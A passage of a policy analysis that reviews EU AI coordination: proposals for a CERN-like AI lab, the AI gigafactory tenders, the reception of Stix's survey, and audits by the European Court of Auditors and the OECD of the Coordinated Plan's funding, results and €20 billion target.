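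JEDI was modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. It would have funded risky projects without running a laboratory, and aimed eventually to spend €1 billion a year. PRAIRIE was mainly a French project, but Stix thought it could be a blueprint for a larger European network. PRAIRIE's partners included Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, which is somewhat at odds with her account of brain drain, where she counts European researchers who work for such companies as a loss.

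Stix does not choose between a single site and a network. The case for a single site is that people who work near each other exchange ideas and change jobs easily. Negele and colleagues make this argument about the EU's AI workforce. That workforce is spread over many small hubs, and only Amsterdam, Berlin and Paris are among the world's top 25. A network is easier for governments to agree on because each keeps its own researchers.

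Investment, by contrast, is concentrated in a few cities. According to the European Commission, more than two-thirds of the EU's AI venture capital goes to ten metropolitan areas, and places outside the capitals and main regional hubs receive less than 1%. The Commission calls this fragmentation too. "Fragmentation" can therefore mean that Europe has too many small centres or that its large centres leave the rest behind, and the remedies for these two problems conflict.

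None of the five proposals has given Europe a single AI laboratory on the scale of CERN. ELLIS now has an institute in Tübingen, where one of the contributors to Negele and colleagues' report works. The idea of a CERN for AI influenced the Commission's Resource for AI Science in Europe, which is meant to support the use of AI in science and improve understanding of AI systems.

### The gigafactories

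The EU's largest current plan for shared AI infrastructure is a set of computing centres that the Commission calls "gigafactories". On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened bidding for up to seven of them, at an expected cost of about €30 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in all. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, the seven would more than double the EU's present AI computing power but would still use American chips.

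As with the €20 billion target, most of the money is not yet certain. Private investors are supposed to provide about €20 billion and public bodies €10 billion. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed only €1 billion, which the participating countries must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027. The EU's commitment is therefore about 3% of the total, or nearly 7% with the minimum national contribution.

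The EU and national governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for construction directly. The EU's share cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. This arrangement protects taxpayers if a site is never finished, and a guaranteed customer should make it easier for the builders to raise money. But the builders still have to find buyers for the rest of the capacity. Open Future points out that these may include the large American cloud companies, whose services at the sites could be exempt from the EU's sovereignty conditions. The plan could then give more business to the companies the EU wants to depend on less.

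The gigafactories would give researchers some of the computing power that ELLIS and CLAIRE had asked for, but would not bring research groups together, since the gigafactories are commercial computing centres spread over as many as seven sites.

Bidding has been slow. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December because no offers had arrived. Interest has since become more visible. Nokia and four other companies are preparing a Nordic-Baltic bid, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). The Commission wants the centres running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). But on 5 November the organisers postponed the deadline for one of the two groups of bids again,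 to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the delay to member states needing more time to complete their budget procedures and commit their share of the money.

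## Who used the survey, and have later evaluations answered the question it left open?

### Citations and the author's later work

There is little sign that policymakers used the survey. Web searches for its title and arXiv number return catalogue entries and reposts, but no policy document that cites it. Such searches miss many citations in the notes of long reports, so some policy documents may still cite it. Stix herself cites it in *Foundations for the Future*.

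Two think-tank papers came to conclusions much like Stix's. Csernatoni (2019), in *An Ambitious Agenda or Big Words?*, described an EU that arguably lagged in funding and research but was shaping a distinctive approach to responsible AI. Brattberg and colleagues (2020), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that the national approaches formed a coherent European one. Anyone reading the Commission's documents in those years could have reached these conclusions independently, so the resemblance is not evidence that either paper drew on the survey.

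Stix had a clearer connection to policy than her survey did. She coordinated the High-Level Expert Group and compiled the European AI Newsletter. In 2021 she published a book chapter presenting the EU as a "third way" between the United States and China, and *Foundations for the Future*, which outlined several forms a European AI agency could take. She now works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. None of this shows that the survey had any influence. The expert group's members wrote its draft guidelines and published them three months before the survey came out. The Commission set up a European AI Office in February 2024, but that doesn't mean it took the idea from Stix.

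### Two other maps of European AI

The 2018 count of start-ups and laboratories by Roland Berger and France Digitale shows which countries had many AI companies and which had few. Stix's survey cannot show this, because she listed programmes and did not count companies. The count does not cover what the Commission had promised, which projects it was paying for or when the funding would end. It may overrepresent French companies, because the two organisations sent their web questionnaire to their own networks and France Digitale is a French association.

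The Joint Research Centre's AI Watch project focused on governments. According to the European Commission (2024), it monitored the Coordinated Plan from the beginning, especially the adoption of national strategies. Readers could use its 2019 work to compare what two governments planned for the same problem, while Stix used national plans only as examples. Her survey is better on subjects that no single country's strategy covers, such as the joint robotics and supercomputing projects and the proposals for a European laboratory.

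Neither map shows whether any of the policies worked, and *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* also leaves that question to future research. The European Court of Auditors (the EU's external auditor) and the OECD have since tried to answer parts of it.

### Did the governments coordinate?

The auditors published their special report in May 2024. They assessed how well the Commission had coordinated the AI plans and regulatory reforms, helped companies deploy and scale up AI, and managed AI research funding (Pingen, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*, 2024). They sent questionnaires to the authorities in charge of AI policy in all 27 member states (Euronews, *Commission should invest more in AI, auditors say*, 2024), and 20 replied. The audit did not cover the AI Act, and its review of research funding stopped at 2022.

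The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* focuses on what the member states have done since 2021. All 27 answered the OECD's questionnaire between July and October 2024, and 23 also took part in interviews. The OECD had fuller coverage than the auditors, but it was less independent, because national authorities validated the notes on their own countries and the European Commission funded the review, as the Commission's *New OECD-EC Report* acknowledges. This makes the OECD's criticisms more persuasive, since neither the Commission nor the governments had much interest in encouraging them.

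The auditors and the OECD both found that nearly every country had written a strategy. The auditors counted four countries without one, and by December 2024 the OECD counted three, all of which were working on one. The European Commission overstated the 2018 plan's effect when it told the auditors that the plan had "evident" success because 23 countries had adopted strategies. France, Finland, Sweden and Germany already had strategies when the plan came out, so it could have prompted at most 19 of the 23, and some of those governments might have written one anyway.

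Fewer governments had a dedicated budget for their AI strategy. Nine of the 20 that answered the auditors had one, and the OECD found the same in 12 of 27. Both figures are just under half, and because the two bodies asked separately, the agreement makes each figure more credible. The other governments pay for AI through individual ministries or broader digital programmes, so they may still spend a lot on it, but the amount is hard to find out.

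There was even less cooperation between countries. The European Court of Auditors concluded that the Commission's coordination had only "limited effects" because the Commission lacked the necessary powers and information. The OECD found that national policies largely followed domestic agendas, with little organised work across borders. National officials generally valued the plan's goals but wanted more practical guidance on reaching them. On this evidence, the light-touch coordination that had interested Stix produced national plans but did little to connect them.

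The OECD names cloud computing, supercomputing and health projects such as the sharing of genomic data as exceptions. In supercomputing, governments had already agreed to share machines and a budget through EuroHPC, whereas the Coordinated Plan relied mostly on each government adjusting its own policy. A common budget may therefore matter more than a common strategy, although three exceptions are too few to prove it. They also suggest Stix was right to give the joint projects so much space.

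The OECD also found that only about a quarter of member states reported programmes to attract and retain AI researchers and postgraduates, and just one reported helping organisations outside universities to recruit AI professionals. Stix had criticised the EU for neglecting AI talent and looked to national plans for better ideas. Five years later, most governments had not turned those ideas into programmes.

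### What the research money produced

The Commission nearly met its target of spending €1.5 billion on AI research between 2018 and 2020. It then fell €600 million short of a €2 billion target for 2021 and 2022, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The auditors blamed the late start of Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020.

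The Commission disagrees about the second period. It says that calls for proposals under Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe programme mobilised more than €3 billion for AI in those two years, more than double the €1.4 billion that the auditors' figures imply. Part of the difference may come from what each side counts as AI, since the Commission now labels AI work in every part of Horizon Europe, including projects mainly about something else. The amount offered in a call can also differ from the amount spent.

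The auditors' findings on results were worse:

- AI projects in Horizon 2020 led to 0.65 patent applications for every €10 million spent, about a quarter below the programme's average of 0.87.
- AI projects did not attract significantly more private co-financing than other Horizon 2020 projects, although the Commission had wanted them to.
- The EU paid for three separate projects to classify types of AI, with no coordination between them.
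- A project on cybersecurity for self-driving cars expanded its plan for using the results from 8 pages to 117, and nothing reached the market.

The patent figure needs some caution, because much AI research ends in papers or free software that nobody tries to patent. On co-financing, the Commission reasonably replied that most of the grants were for early research, which the EU funds in full, so industry's contribution would appear elsewhere. But it had no figures for that contribution yet, and promised to get them from future reports by its industry partnership.

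The auditors thought the shared infrastructure had been slow to start, including the AI-on-demand platform, which grew out of AI4EU, the €20 million project in Stix's survey. The Commission replied that an ecosystem takes time to build and that the platform now offered more than 193,000 "AI assets". It also reported that over 90% of its digital innovation hubs declared some expertise in AI, whereas in 2019 the hubs had worked mainly on robotics. These figures show that the services exist, but judging whether they help would require data on how many companies used them and what changed as a result.

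The auditors and the Commission had a similar dispute over the European Innovation Council, which gives grants to young companies and buys shares in them. The auditors found that its share purchases up to the end of 2022 had added little to European AI. The Commission objected that this left out the grants and a recovery in 2023, and that it had committed over €440 million to AI companies between 2021 and 2023. The objection to the cut-off date is fair, but it does less to answer the auditors' broader point about scale. Mihails Kozlovs, who led the audit, later compared the Council's 2024 budget of €256 million with more than $6 billion in the United States for the same purpose, in the European Court of Auditors' *ECA Journal* (2026).

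### How the Commission and the governments replied

The auditors' five recommendations had eight parts. The Commission accepted four parts and refused the other four, which Science|Business considered an unusually high number. National ministers gave their view in November 2024, in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024).

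| What the auditors recommended | Commission | National ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess the EU's investment targets | Accepted | Agreed |
| Agree on investment targets for each country | Refused | Warned against binding targets |
| Monitor the AI plan regularly | Accepted | Welcomed new monitoring |
| Consider a special fund for small AI companies | Refused | Doubtful |
| Give small companies one access point to AI facilities | Accepted | Agreed |
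| Label AI spending across the whole EU budget | Refused | Preferred to avoid the extra burden |
| Set AI-specific performance targets and indicators | Refused | Asked for a review of the need |
| Do more to get research results used | Accepted | Agreed |

The Commission argued that national targets could increase fragmentation, because every government might spend on the same popular areas, such as generative AI. Pooling money at EU level would avoid this. The risk is real, but an EU-wide target without national shares leaves no particular government responsible for a shortfall. The ministers' support is not independent confirmation, since their governments would have had to meet the targets.

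The Commission pointed out that the current budget rules provide for tracking only climate, biodiversity and gender equality. Labelling AI spending as well would require new rules and more paperwork for everyone who receives EU money. That is a practical reason not to start halfway through a budget period, but the disagreement over the €3 billion makes it less convincing as a reason never to do it. The ministers were more open than the Commission on indicators, and agreed with the auditors that measurable targets were needed.

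### Was the €20 billion target met?

The question was still open in 2024. The auditors found that the target was too vague and had not changed since 2018, and that it was unclear how much each country should contribute. Both the Commission and the ministers conceded that the target could "no longer serve as a benchmark".

In September 2025 the OECD and the Commission published a method for estimating total AI investment in the EU. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* estimates that it was about €257 billion in 2023, within a range of €220 billion to €294 billion, and describes the target of €20 billion a year as "largely met". The central estimate is almost thirteen times that target.

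The method starts from national statistics on spending such as software, equipment and research, and multiplies each by an estimate of the share that is due to AI. For example, if a country spent €10 billion on software and the estimated share was 5%, the method would count €500 million as AI investment. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* explains that the shares come from patents, university courses and workforce data. Any error in the shares carries through to the total. The definition of AI investment is also very broad. Skills, which include the pay of AI specialists and training by companies, make up 41% of the €257 billion, and data and equipment make up another 37%.

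Research and development accounts for only 13%, but that is about €33 billion, so the EU would have passed the target on research alone. The EU could meet its target comfortably and remain far behind the United States. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* estimates American AI research spending at about €90 billion and Germany's at about €10 billion.

The new estimate infers AI spending from national totals instead of tracing the money, so it doesn't resolve the auditors' complaint. It cannot show which governments paid their share or whether the Coordinated Plan led anyone to invest more. The OECD's own review found that most member states cannot easily separate AI from the rest of their digital spending, and that few have had outsiders evaluate their strategies.

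Kozlovs sees the same weakness in InvestAI. He puts the EU's direct contribution at €20 billion, well above Negele and colleagues' figure for new public money. But he writes that it is not clear "if, how, or when" national governments will provide their part. The EU has since announced a further €100 billion in a package on technological sovereignty, and in June 2026 Open Future was still asking whether anyone could verify such claims.
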